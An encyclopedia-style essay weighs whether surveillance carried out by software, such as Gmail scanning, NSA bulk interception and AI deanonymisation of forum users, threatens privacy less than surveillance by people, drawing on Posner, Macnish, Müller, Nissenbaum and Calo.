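# Public acceptance of surveillance by machines rather than people

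## What it means to be watched by a machine

In machine observation, software collects and analyses information about people, and no person looks at it at that stage. Much of ordinary life is now observed this way. Banks use software to check card payments for fraud, police forces use cameras that read number plates, and email providers filter their customers' mail.

Email is probably the most familiar case. Gmail has 3 billion users, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* (2026), and Google's software processes their messages to block spam and fraudulent mail and to suggest replies. Some people took this to mean that Google "reads" its users' mail. Google replied in *Ensuring your security and privacy within Gmail* (2018) that no one at the company does so, except with a user's consent or where security requires it, such as when investigating a bug or abuse. That reply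 reflects a common intuition that monitoring matters less when a computer does it and no human looks at the data.

In *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, Müller (2009) wrote that it would seem silly to worry about the phone company's computer that counts call minutes and prints the bill. He then asked why anyone should worry if a computer at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, processes the same calls. In December 2005 President George W. Bush had admitted ordering the NSA to listen in on communications without court orders, and the lawyer Charles Fried, a former solicitor general, asked whether such "impersonal, computerized screening" truly violated anyone's privacy. No person listens in either the phone company's billing or the NSA programme, but the two differ in nearly everything else, including what happens to the data next.

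### Five stages of monitoring

It helps to divide monitoring into five stages:

- Collection: a device or program takes in information about a person.
- Storage: the operator keeps that information, for a second or for decades.
- Machine analysis: software sorts, searches or scores the information. It may raise a flag, which is a signal that someone should look at an item or a person, or act on them.
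- Human review: a person looks at data that a machine has collected or picked out.
- Action: the operator or the system does something as a result, such as blocking a message, closing an account or calling the police.

The European Court of Human Rights used a similar division in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), which concerned bulk interception, in which an intelligence service takes in communications wholesale. The court described interception and initial retention, then a mostly automated search using "selectors" such as an email address, then a first look by an analyst, and finally the use of the results, which can include passing them to other states. The British government argued that meaningful interference with privacy could occur only when communications were selected for examination, which matches the everyday intuition. The court instead saw a gradual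 process, in which interception followed by the immediate discarding of part of the traffic was no great interference, but the interference grew with each later step.

The same stages apply to Gmail. Google has to collect a message in order to deliver it, and it stores the message in the user's mailbox. Gemini, Google's AI model, is now built into Gmail, which raises the further question of what the model keeps. Google states in *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) that Gemini processes only what the user asks it to and does not keep the data afterwards, and that the company does not train its foundational models on personal emails. That promise covers Gemini inside the mailbox. If a user with a personal account chooses to share the same emails with the separate Gemini app or with Google's search services, other terms apply, and Google warns in *Learn how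 Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* that it may then use the emails for training.

According to Google, nearly all mail is seen only by machines during automated analysis, but people may see it if the company later reviews it. Under the Gmail policies that Google updated in November 2025, the company may review content after being told of a possible violation. It may then limit or close the account, and in cases of child abuse it may report the user to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. Human access also varies between products that run on the same model. *How Gemini in Gmail Protects Your Privacy* (iPhone in Canada, 2026) explains that people may see some chats in the standalone Gemini app if the user has left activity history on, while Google says that nobody reviews what users do with Gemini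 inside Gmail.

Some stages may also be skipped. A spam filter goes straight from analysis to action, with no person looking in between. If it buries a job offer by mistake, the recipient is harmed by a false positive, a flag raised on something harmless. The lack of a human reader is no comfort in this case, since one would have helped.

How many harmless people are flagged for human review depends on which error the operator most wants to avoid. Müller observes that losing a wanted message is the unacceptable error for a spam filter, so the designers let some junk through. A program that searches for something very rare and very dangerous, such as a terrorist, has to avoid misses instead, and will flag many innocent people. An assurance that humans look only at what the software flags is therefore worth more in some systems than in others, and people who hear it usually don't know how often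 the software flags someone.

### Three questions about the intuition

Discussions of machine observation often fail to separate three questions: whether people accept it more readily than observation by a person, whether they are right to, and what follows if they do.

Acceptance here means willingness to be monitored, which researchers measure by ratings, choices or behaviour. These measures need not agree with one another. Acceptance does not seem to depend simply on whether the watcher is a machine. Cotton (2026), in *Why the New Surveillance Doesn’t Feel Like Surveillance at All*, points out that Americans have been spray-painting, cutting down and shooting at licence-plate cameras while millions of them confide fears and symptoms to chatbots, which are also machines. Cotton argues that a camera on a pole is visibly a watcher and its misuse is easy to picture (a police officer in Florida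 is accused of using such cameras to track his estranged wife hundreds of times), whereas a chatbot does not trigger the instinct to manage how one looks to others. This is an essayist's interpretation of current events, not a measurement, but it suggests that people may be responding to whether a system feels like an observer, which is a poor guide to who can access the data.

Whether people are right to mind surveillance less when a machine does it is a question for philosophy and law, because the answer depends on what privacy is and what violates it. Surveys cannot settle it, since people can be comfortable with something that wrongs them or uneasy about something harmless. A company therefore cannot prove that its scanning is innocent by citing its users' comfort.

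Even if the intuition is sound, the question about consequences stays open. If people object less to machines, governments and firms can monitor more people with less resistance. The privacy question and the consequences question can have different answers. The philosopher Kevin Macnish argues in *Mass Surveillance* (2020) that automated mass surveillance involves no significant loss of privacy, but he calls mass surveillance deeply problematic for other reasons. Someone could equally hold that a spam filter does intrude on privacy, but too little to matter.

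### From matching to interpreting

For most of history, the main limit on surveillance was labour. The Stasi, the East German secret police, employed people to steam open letters, and by Müller's account it managed to check all the mail coming in from the West but not all the mail going out. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum suggested that many countries had little government surveillance perhaps only because someone had to listen to every tapped call. He feared that speech-recognising machines would discard the dull conversations and hand over transcripts of the rest. Calo (2010) recounts Weizenbaum's concern in *Peeping HALs* and describes a general pattern in which AI replaces people at various stages of observation, allowing it on a scale that was impracticable before.

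Until recently, though, machines could do only a narrow part of surveillance, mostly matching content against known items. A Google spokesperson told Business Insider that the company gives each known image of child abuse a "unique digital fingerprint" that its systems can recognise in Gmail and elsewhere. Such a program finds copies of images that somebody has already catalogued. Keyword filters don't need an exact copy, but they are crude. Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, gives the example of Chinese censorship by words and phrases, which was easy to get around. He also thinks Google stopped using the content of Gmail messages to target advertisements because the keyword data was so poor. Software for finding patterns in large databases already existed when Müller wrote, and he judged it well suited to credit card and phone records,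 but less efficient on the content of communications or security camera recordings.

Those are the two kinds of material that language models and vision models now handle well. The new Gmail features show the difference in a benign setting. A user can ask who quoted for the bathroom renovation last year, "instead of hunting for keywords", as Google puts it, and Gemini finds the answer and summarises it. Another feature works out who matters to the user, partly by inferring relationships from the content of messages. The same ability can be applied to American intelligence databases, the subject of Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026). A language model "matches on meaning, not exact words", according to that article, so a model asked who is organising a protest can pick out a person whose messages never contain the word "protest".

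Cameras have changed in a similar way. Stanley (2025), in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, explains that older video software could detect only a fixed set of objects, each learned from many labelled pictures. A vision language model can also use general knowledge. It may find a zebra without ever having seen a picture of one, because it has learned from text that a zebra is like a horse with stripes. Instead of picking from a menu, the operator can type a request for an alert when the dog jumps on the couch or, as Stanley notes with alarm, when a Black man enters the neighbourhood. Analysing video this way cost roughly ten cents an hour when he wrote. He also reported that the results were erratic. He warned that a tool just reliable enough for people to stop checking it leads to false accusations, and that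 a better tool invites closer scrutiny of more people.

Language models have made it easier to identify people from their anonymous posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the names, links and handles, then gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each person's posts. The agent correctly named 226 of the users, or 67%, and about nine in ten of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The 67% probably overstates the danger to a careful user because, as the researchers acknowledge, people who openly link their accounts are easier to identify than people who are hiding. A separate test matched forum accounts against a large pool of LinkedIn profiles, with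 the system tuned so that 99% of its guesses were correct. The language-model method found 45.1% of the matches, while an adaptation of the older, classical technique found 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues stress that the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but the search now costs less. Pseudonymous users were safe because nobody would spend hours identifying an ordinary person, and that protection has gone. The lower cost also matters for information that seems too trivial to guard. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that powerful AI can assemble scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale.

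Interpretation also makes it harder to separate machine analysis from human review. When a keyword filter flags a message, a person then has to read it. With a language model, the person can ask a question about a million messages and read the answer. Schneier compares that answer to the report of a private detective who has bugged a house. The client never hears the tapes but learns what everybody said. An official who used a model this way could truthfully say that no one had opened the messages. It makes more sense to count reading the answer as human review, since a person is looking at what the machine picked out. In Gmail, the owner of the mailbox asks the questions, but the technique would also work for someone else with access to the messages.

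### Three views

Opinion on machine observation falls into three main camps, and they place the trouble at different stages.

One view, the access account, is that machine observation spares privacy, because a person loses privacy only when someone who can understand the information actually gets it, which normally happens at human review. Another, the control account, is that machine observation is itself an intrusion, because privacy depends on people's control over their information, and they lose that control at collection, whether or not anyone ever looks. Macnish (2018) compares the two in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, and notes that the bulk collection of internet data that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 was a significant invasion of privacy on the control account, but nothing on that scale on the access account. A third view is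 that the danger lies in power, whether people or machines do the watching. For the philosopher Tom Simpson (2018), the key issue in surveillance by both states and companies is the centralisation of power that big data makes possible, and its effect on people's freedom.

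## The case that machine observation spares privacy

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge in Chicago, made one of the best-known statements of this view in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, which the Washington Post published in 2005, a few days after the NSA's programme became public. He granted that the government was gathering vast amounts of personal data, but wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". He explained that computers searched the data for names, addresses and phone numbers that might have intelligence value, and that a computer "is not a sentient being".

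He was making two arguments. The first is that privacy suffers only if someone perceives the data. The second is practical. Officers could never have read so much data, so computers sifted it first, which kept most of it from any officer's eyes. The practical argument would still hold if a computer search were a small intrusion, provided that reading by a person is a larger one. It is weak because it compares the computer search with officers reading everything, which nobody was proposing. The realistic alternative was to collect much less, and the computers only protected people from an agency that already had their messages.

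Posner was also relaxed about human review. He wrote that the data that "make the cut" contain clues to possible threats, and that the only valid ground for forbidding officers to inspect them was the fear that officials would use them to blackmail or intimidate the administration's political enemies. He thought this danger more remote than ever, because American government had become "a sieve" that could not keep an interesting secret for long. The NSA programme fits this claim poorly. By his own later account, the agency widened its surveillance immediately after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the public did not learn of it for more than four years.

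In *Wire Trap* (2006), a follow-up article in The New Republic, Posner distinguished more carefully between surveillance by machines and by people. He wrote that a computer search of phone calls neither invades privacy nor violates the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law that requires warrants for much intelligence wiretapping. The law would, however, restrict an officer who wanted to scrutinise a conversation that the program had picked out. Posner thought those restrictions too strict and suggested replacing warrants with a rule under which the government could search communications to detect terrorism but could not use what it found for any other purpose. If it discovered a tax evader, for example, it could neither prosecute him nor sue for the back taxes. Posner noted that no such rule existed.

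Posner spent only a clause on the idea that a computer can't invade privacy because it isn't sentient. The legal scholar Ian Kerr (2019), in *Schrödinger's Robot*, calls this "the received view" in privacy law and rejects it. Philosophers have since tried to supply the argument that Posner left out.

### The unopened diary

The argument starts from the access account, which Macnish explains with a diary. He imagines leaving it in a coffee shop and returning half an hour later to find that a stranger has it. She hands it back and explains that she picked it up to keep it safe and never opened it. Macnish thinks he lost control of the diary for those thirty minutes but lost no privacy, because nobody read it.

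He then varies the story. The owner is now a public figure whose secrets are worth money, and the stranger can behave in four ways:

| What the stranger does | Loss of privacy | Loss of security |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the diary shut and returns it | No | No |
| Reads it and keeps quiet | Yes | No |
| Reads it and demands £100,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves it shut, pretends to have read it and demands £100,000 | No | Yes |

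In the last case the owner is frightened and blackmailed although nobody has learned anything. Macnish judges this worse than the case of the silent reader. He concludes that control and privacy are different, and that people confuse them because losing control of information makes them vulnerable, which feels much like losing privacy.

One objection is that a stranger who finds a diary is very different from an agency that goes looking for one. Macnish answers with the case of a spy who aims a laser microphone at a couple's windows. The couple suspect this and point speakers playing music at the glass, so the spy hears nothing. He has wronged them by trying, but their conversation is still private. By the same reasoning, a government that collects messages and never looks at them may do something wrong, but it does not violate privacy.

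Macnish observes that the intelligence agencies hold the access account, while their critics tend to hold the control account, which has much more support in the academic literature. Mainz (2021) combines the two in *I Know What You Will Do Next Summer*, arguing that people have privacy to the extent that others lack certain kinds of access to their information, but that their *right* to privacy depends on "Negative Control" over that access. On his view, a government could violate someone's right to privacy while their privacy remained intact.

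### From the diary to the machine

In the coffee shop, the only possible reader is a person. Bulk interception is harder to judge, because software does go through the messages, looking for key words or phrases. Macnish's 2018 article left this question open, and he admitted how much hung on it. If access by an automated system counts, he wrote, then even the access account implies a gross violation of privacy, covering everything that the systems searched. *Mass Surveillance* gives his answer two years later, and the argument has three steps:

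1. A person loses informational privacy only when someone who can understand the meaning of private information about them actually accesses it.
2. Automated systems do not understand the meaning of what they process.
3. Therefore automated systems cannot by themselves diminish anyone's privacy.

The first premise uses a strong sense of access, which requires a subject that perceives or understands the information. In a weaker sense, any acquisition of information is access, so a photocopier has access to every letter it copies. The strong sense is attractive because the weak one would imply that the photocopier invades privacy.

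For the second premise, Macnish draws on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. As *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) recounts, Searle had met researchers who claimed that their programs understood stories. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with piles of Chinese symbols and English rules for matching some symbols with others. Unknown to him, the people outside call one pile a story and another a set of questions about it, and they call the symbols he hands back his answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. If someone passes him a joke in Chinese and then tells him the same joke in English, he will get only the English one. Searle concluded, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia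 of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, that computers "merely use syntactic rules to manipulate symbol strings".

Suppose the papers passed into Searle's Chinese room are the private letters of a whole Chinese city, and the rules tell Searle, who reads no Chinese, which ones to drop into a tray. He could do this for years without learning that anyone was ill, in love or in debt. If a person can sort every letter in the city without invading the writers' privacy, it is hard to see how a computer doing the same thing would.

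Language models can now summarise a mailbox, but their fluent answers alone do not refute the second premise, because the room in Searle's thought experiment also answers perfectly. Critics have to argue either that such models do understand, or, like Kerr, that a machine which forms reliable beliefs about people can diminish their privacy without being conscious.

### Harm without a loss of privacy

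Macnish denies that privacy is the most significant problem with mass surveillance, but he does not offer his argument as a defence of the practice. In one of his examples, a robot gathers evidence that somebody has broken the law and starts legal proceedings, as its makers programmed it to do. The accused is in serious trouble even though no person has formed any view of them.

Macnish's 2018 article asks three questions that the philosopher Jonathan Wolff uses to sort risky situations: who decides to take the risk, who gains from it and who is harmed if it goes badly. While a diary is in its owner's hands, one person fills all three roles. Once a stranger has it, she decides whether to sell the contents and keeps the money, and the owner is harmed. Wolff thinks bankers were arguably in the stranger's position before the crash of 2007–08, when they gambled with other people's money. Macnish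 calls whoever gains control of the information the New Controller, and the most worrying New Controller is a state. Citizens who think the state may look at their data may stay away from a lawful demonstration. This chilling effect can occur even if no official ever looks.

Macnish thinks that critics of the agencies would have a stronger case if they dropped the complaint about privacy. An agency can reply that it reads only a few messages, each for a good reason. That reply doesn't address the vulnerability of everyone else whose messages the agency holds.

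Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, also argue that losing control of information is not the same as losing privacy, but they begin by asking why anyone wants privacy. They distinguish two interests that people often confuse. Security interests concern avoiding harm from what others know, such as a thief's use of one's bank details. The interest in "privacy per se" comes from caring how other people see us. People usually know more about themselves than others do, so they can choose what to show, and they show different things to different people. Someone who wants to seem witty may make a remark and, if nobody laughs, learn that he is less witty than he thought. Elliott and Soifer believe that people develop a self through many such attempts, and that privacy is valuable because it makes these attempts possible.

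Elliott and Soifer compare machine observation to being watched by the neighbour's cat. A few people might feel self-conscious in front of the cat, but most would agree that its owner is the one to worry about, because she can attach meaning to what she sees. They think AI systems are more like the cat. On this account, a database that nobody opens does not in itself threaten privacy, because it has no opinion of anyone. This gives people's ease with machines a rationale it otherwise lacks, since they may be responding, correctly, to the absence of anyone who could think less of them.

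The cat is a good analogy for what happens inside the machine but a poor one for its output, because a cat can't tell its owner what it saw. Elliott and Soifer accept that stored information creates a risk that somebody will look at it, and that an algorithm can lead to a person being refused a mortgage even if nobody looks. They therefore say that people who worry about their privacy when companies gather data are not wrong to worry, but have largely misidentified what is at stake.

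To show that privacy and security are separate interests, Elliott and Soifer use the philosopher Tony Doyle's example of a "perfect voyeur", who watches someone and never does anything harmful with what he learns. Doyle argued in 2009 that covert watching is not wrong if nobody ever discovers or publicises it. Elliott and Soifer disagree. They hold that the voyeur leaves his victim's security interests untouched but still violates her privacy, because he now has a view of her that she had no part in shaping.

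Both Doyle's view and Elliott and Soifer's support the case for machine observation. If Doyle is right, even a person does no wrong by watching secretly and without causing harm, so neither does a machine that meets the same conditions. If Elliott and Soifer are right, the wrong is that a person forms an impression, which a machine does not do. But few real systems meet Doyle's conditions, because governments and firms build them to act on the results, and the public has known about bulk collection since Snowden.

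### What software leaves out

A practical argument for machines, which doesn't depend on how privacy is defined, is that people who can look up others' records sometimes do so for their own reasons. NSA staff used their access to look at information on partners and former partners, apparently often enough that the agency had a word for it, LoveInt (short for "love intelligence"). Garfinkel, who mentioned this in a 2018 talk on the future of surveillance, said that something weird would have to happen before software did the same. *Automate and chill*, a critical article from Open Rights Group, quotes David Omand, a former director of GCHQ (the British counterpart of the NSA), as saying that human readers of email "might be tempted", whereas the computers that search it "are not conscious beings" and select only what they are lawfully programmed to select.

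LoveInt supports this argument because people, not software, committed the abuse, but it also shows the argument's limit. The staff who looked up their former partners were searching databases that machines had filled, and the Florida police officer accused of tracking his wife would also have depended on automatic cameras. Automation therefore prevents this kind of abuse only where it removes people's power to query the data, and an agency can easily automate collection without removing that power.

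Garfinkel's main argument is that some surveillance exposes much less than other surveillance. If a police officer with no tools wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb, the officer can open it and see everything inside, some of which may be very personal, or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a trained dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog is perfectly accurate, the officer learns from it whether the bag contains a bomb and nothing else. The owner can also easily check the search, by seeing that the officer used a dog and hearing whether it barked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* counts the use of drug-sniffing dogs as surveillance, which is compatible with Garfinkel's argument.

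Real dogs make mistakes. Suppose that ten thousand bags include one bomb, and that the dog never misses a bomb but barks at one harmless bag in a hundred. Officers will then open about a hundred harmless bags. The dog has spared about 9,900 people if officers would otherwise have opened every bag, but it has exposed about a hundred if they would otherwise have opened none. Whether the dog protects privacy therefore depends on what the police would have done without it, and Posner's practical argument has the same difficulty.

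Some computer searches come closer to sparing privacy because they don't give the government everyone's records. Garfinkel describes a robber who has hit three banks, and police who want to know which phones were in use near all of them. Traditionally, the police would collect the records of the nearby phone masts, which cover tens of thousands of people, and look for a name that appears on all three lists. Secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique, lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. The police could use it to learn only the names on all three lists, perhaps one or two people. Garfinkel also cites a protocol that finds tax fraud by spotting mismatches between companies' accounts without collecting the accounts, and he believed that the Estonian government had used it. These searches meet more of the critics' objections than the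 ones Posner defended. Posner asked the public not to mind that the government had their messages, but the police in the bank example never receive the records of people who aren't on all three lists.

Software is also easier to audit. It can log each search automatically, whereas a human analyst must be trusted to record it. Investigators can measure a face recognition system's error rate and debate whether it is too high. They can rarely do this for an officer's hunch that someone looks suspicious, although officers stop and search people on such hunches. An agency that wants to keep its method secret could use a cryptographic tool called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it is still following the procedure the public approved, without revealing the details.

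Garfinkel presented these as things a government could do, after opening with what governments were already doing, such as Chinese provinces using face recognition to identify and fine jaywalkers. In *Why 2007 Is Not Like 1984* (2007), the legal scholar Ric Simmons is more optimistic about the record, arguing that new technologies had mostly enhanced privacy over the previous 150 years and that many invasive surveillance tools were simply the government's response to that gain.

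### When a person reads the flagged item

The access account holds that privacy is lost at human review, so its supporters can't treat that review as a formality. If an officer reads a harmless message because software flagged it, the sender loses as much privacy as if the officer had picked it out by hand. Elliott and Soifer say that privacy is "lost" when someone comes upon information by chance, as when a letter blows out of a window, and "violated" when someone deliberately seeks it and should not have. Human review is always deliberate, so whether it violates privacy depends on whether it was proper.

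Müller argues that if data-mining tags somebody as a suspect, the tag is not sufficient legal grounds for breaching that person's privacy. He also thinks the appeal to unthinking machines defeats itself, because a machine that does not understand the data needs a human to complete the analysis, and that human breaches privacy. A defender of the access account can reply that this applies only to people whose data someone actually reads. That reply is fair, but it makes the number of those people, and the reasons for reading about each of them, central to the defence.

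Posner reported that FBI agents disliked chasing clues from the NSA's interceptions because 99 out of 100, and perhaps more, led nowhere. He considered this normal for intelligence work, which he compared to looking for a needle in a haystack. On the access account, though, most of the privacy lost in such a programme is probably lost by people who had nothing to do with terrorism. Posner did not think the computers were separating the guilty from the innocent. He wanted officers to have information from innocent people too, such as the unwitting neighbours of terrorists.

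People can also lose privacy before anyone opens their messages. When the dog barks, the officer learns something about the bag, and when an email is flagged as possibly extremist, the reviewer gets information about its sender, which may be false. The reviewer learns far more from a language model's summary. Searle learns nothing from the letters in his room, but by Macnish's first premise the letter writers lose privacy once the people outside understand the answers he hands out.

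By the same reasoning, anyone who relies on the access account has reason to want operators to delete the messages that the software passes over, since a person may later read any that are kept. They also have reason to want operators to tell people when someone has read their data. Macnish argues that a person who cannot find out whether the New Controller has looked will rationally behave as if it has, and in that case people feel little freer even if no one looked.

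## The case that machine observation is an intrusion

People who think machine observation is itself an intrusion usually start from the control account of privacy. In its classic version, which Müller quotes, the legal scholar Alan Westin described privacy in 1967 as people's claim to determine for themselves "when, how and to what extent" others receive information about them.

The control account is good at explaining what is wrong with eavesdropping. Suppose a woman tells a friend a secret in a café while a stranger at the next table listens in. *The Epistemology of Privacy* (Hernández, 2025) uses a case like this to compare the two accounts. On the access account the woman loses privacy to both listeners, because both heard her, but on the control account she loses it only to the stranger, because she chose to tell her friend.

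On the usual reading of the control account, people lose privacy when bulk interception collects their messages, even if no analyst ever looks them up. The argument doesn't depend on whether software searches the messages, and it would apply equally to a warehouse of stolen letters that nobody had opened.

### Losing control without being read

Access theorists reply that losing control is only a threat to privacy, not a loss of it. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a neighbour who invents an X-ray device that sees through walls. She could no longer keep him from seeing into her house by closing her doors, but she thought he would violate her right to privacy only when he trained the device on it. William Parent later changed the case so that the neighbour aims the device but refuses to look through it, and thought that even this only threatened her privacy. A database that an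 agency could search but hasn't is a similar case.

Julie Inness, whom Macnish treats as the most thorough defender of the control account, took the opposite view of such cases. She imagined hiding under her bed from a peeping Tom at the window. He doesn't see her, but she would still shout that he was invading her privacy, not threatening it. For Inness, the man wrongs her by making her hide in a place she is supposed to control. Macnish answers that the shout is justified because the man has invaded a private space by looking into the bedroom, but that he has gained no information about her. Macnish also warns against relying on what people say in such moments, because "invading" is quicker to say than "threatening" and has more impact.

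This reply works for information, but a mailbox is arguably a private space too. Macnish accepts that the argument might succeed if the state hacked into somebody's email account. He thinks interception in transit is more like scanning a letter that a courier carries in a borrowed briefcase. The courier and the owner of the briefcase let the state scan it, and the state does not read the letter. Macnish does not deny that this invades a private space, but he thinks the permission makes the matter less clear. The analogy is weak here, though, because the companies that carry a message give the permission without asking the person who wrote it.

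Menges (2020), in *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, tries to defend the control account against these cases by asking which kind of control privacy requires. He borrows a distinction from the debate about free will between "leeway control", the ability to choose whether something happens, and "source control", being the right kind of source of it if it happens. Philosophers separate the two with thought experiments named after Harry Frankfurt. In one, a neurosurgeon has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain that will make him vote for Obama if he shows any inclination to vote for someone else. Jones decides on his own to vote for Obama, so the chip never activates. He could not have done otherwise, but the vote still seems his own.

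Menges gives a matching version of the diary case. The stranger in the coffee shop has decided to read the last entry by 3 pm, and she is too strong for the owner to stop her. At 2.55 the owner comes back, worried that he is becoming forgetful, and asks her to read that entry, which he wrote about it that morning. She would have read it anyway, so he had no choice about whether she learned what it said, but she learned it because he wanted her to. Menges thinks the owner has kept his privacy, and concludes that privacy consists in source control.

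Suppose the NSA has data showing that Anna emailed her psychotherapist on Friday at noon. Until someone looks this up, Anna can still tell the agency herself, so she has not lost source control. She loses it if an employee finds the record first. Surprisingly for a control theorist, Menges therefore agrees with Keith Alexander, the NSA's director at the time of the Snowden revelations, that collection alone did not diminish anyone's privacy. He still thinks the programme may have been illegitimate, partly for Macnish's reasons and partly because it weakened people's protection from the power of others. An agency could gain such power by reading the data or "by letting machines analyze them", for example to target political campaigns.

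Menges rejects leeway control partly because it implies that, if every event is determined in advance, nobody has a real choice and so nobody has privacy, even over a diary locked in a safe. This isn't a strong reason, since a defender of leeway control can mean choice in the everyday sense, in which the owner of a safe decides who sees inside it whether or not determinism is true. Menges relies mainly on the intuition that an unread diary is still private, and he admits that other people's intuitions differ. On his version, privacy is lost only when information flows "to another agent". It therefore matters whether the software that analyses Anna's email is the relevant kind of agent, a question the control account seemed to avoid.

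### Müller's dilemma

Müller accepts a central claim of the access account, that a violation of privacy requires someone to understand the information. He argues that data mining, the automated search for patterns in large collections of data, violates privacy anyway:

1. Agencies systematically analyse people's data by data mining.
2. The machine that does the analysis either understands the data or does not.
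3. If it understands the data, it has breached privacy.
4. If it does not, a human being must complete the analysis, and that breaches privacy.
5. Therefore data mining breaches privacy.

If Müller is right, an agency cannot justify a search by saying that only machines carried it out. He assumes that the agency is entirely benevolent, so his conclusion does not depend on anyone misusing the results.

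The argument is valid, so it fails only if a premise is false, and the fourth is the most doubtful. Müller supported that premise with the expert opinion of the time. Mary DeRosa had written in 2004 that data mining was unlikely to be useful "as the only source for a conclusion or decision". K. A. Taipale, who generally supported data mining, had recommended that it not automatically trigger police action. Müller also cited press reports about an American counterterrorism database of 325,000 names, which officials said represented a little over 200,000 people. About 32,000 of them were coded "armed and dangerous" but had the lowest handling code, which meant that nobody told the FBI if they turned up. Officials apparently did not trust the list enough to act on it.

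However, DeRosa was judging the tools of 2004, and Taipale was making a recommendation, which agencies can ignore. Spam filters and programs that block bank cards already complete their analysis without a person. Macnish imagines a robot that starts legal proceedings by itself, which would have more serious results. In each case the machine may understand nothing, yet its actions have consequences. No human reads the data, so by Müller's own definition nobody has breached privacy.

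Müller's conclusion is also broader than his premises. He objects to blanket analysis of whole populations, but his fourth premise covers only people whose data someone reads. To cover everyone else, he needs a separate argument about authorisation. A customer who lets a phone company store call records for billing has not agreed to any other analysis of them, so a new analysis needs new permission. That argument would protect everyone in the database, but it is an argument from control, and it is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody's privacy is violated until someone understands the information.

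The fourth premise becomes less plausible as software needs less human help. But software that can do what only analysts could do in 2007 is more likely to have understanding, and so to fall under the third premise. Müller's argument would fail for a machine that could do all of an analyst's work without understanding any of it. Macnish's argument also raises the question of whether such a machine is possible.

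### What happens to the data

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, thinks the important question is what happens to the data after a machine collects it, not whether the machine understands it. In a 2014 Guardian article, *NSA robots are 'collecting' your data, too, and they're getting away with it*, he compared being watched by a computer to being watched by a dog. People don't mind the dog, because it won't remember the details and can't tell anyone. A computer may understand no more than the dog does, but it can store what it takes in, make decisions based on it and pass it on to people, and the person being watched can't check whether it does.

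Macnish could accept all of this and classify the harms under security, as he did with the blackmailer who never opened the diary. Schneier has shown that "only a computer sees it" is a poor reassurance, because a computer's decision can hurt people who have kept their privacy, but he has not shown that machine observation reduces privacy in Macnish's sense.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy means information flows by the norms of its setting, so privacy depends partly on who receives the information and on what terms. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) defines a flow by the person the information is about, the sender, the receiver, the type of information and the rule under which it passes. A doctor who tells a stranger about a patient's illness breaks the rule of confidentiality, but the doctor may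 tell a specialist who is treating the patient.

The theory offers an answer to Müller's opening puzzle about the phone company's computer and the NSA's. Both process the same calls without needing to understand them, but the records go to different recipients under different rules. Customers expect the phone company to use their call records for billing, and the norms of telephone service don't include sending those records to an intelligence agency. The NSA's computer can therefore breach privacy even if it understands no more than the billing computer and no analyst ever looks at the records.

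Register and colleagues identify four ways an AI system can change the flow of information: it may collect new types of information, involve third parties, be a new kind of receiver or follow new rules. They use therapy to illustrate the last two. Patients may confide in a therapist partly because the therapist can empathise, so a program that can't is a different kind of receiver even if it gets the same information. Therapists also break confidentiality if a patient poses a serious danger to themselves or others. A program could betray patients' trust by reporting too readily or leave someone in danger by reporting too late.

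Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, breaking a norm isn't necessarily wrong, but it is a reason to ask whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting, such as the patient's health, and how it affects individuals and society. These questions matter a great deal for machine observation because norms change. Once people are used to software reading their mail, the theory no longer treats it as a breach. Critics can still argue that the practice serves bad purposes, but they can no longer object simply that nobody expected it. The theory's objection to machine observation is therefore clearest when the practice is new, and it weakens as people accept the practice.

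### Machines that feel like company

Calo argues that a machine can take away people's solitude even if it gathers no information for anyone. People tend to treat a machine with a face, a voice or a conversational manner as if it were a person. If such machines turn up in cars, bedrooms and bathrooms, people may never quite feel alone. Here AI replaces the human "as subject", not only in the task of observing, and its presence alone affects people.

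Calo draws on Westin to explain the value of solitude. Westin thought that people need moments "off stage" when they can be tender, angry or irritable and break minor social rules, and that nobody could bear to be "on" all the time. The legal scholar Julie Cohen adds that if someone monitors every false start, people's choices will drift towards "the bland and the mainstream".

As evidence that machines can produce this feeling, Calo cites Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who repeated experiments on how people treat one another but replaced one of the people with a computer. Their subjects responded to the computer's flattery and criticism. At Harvard, Terry Burnham and Brian Hare had 96 volunteers play a game in which they could anonymously give money or keep it. Players who saw a photograph of Kismet, a robot designed to provoke social reactions, gave about 30% more. In a British study,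 people paid for coffee on the honour system far more often when the picture above the collection box showed eyes rather than flowers.

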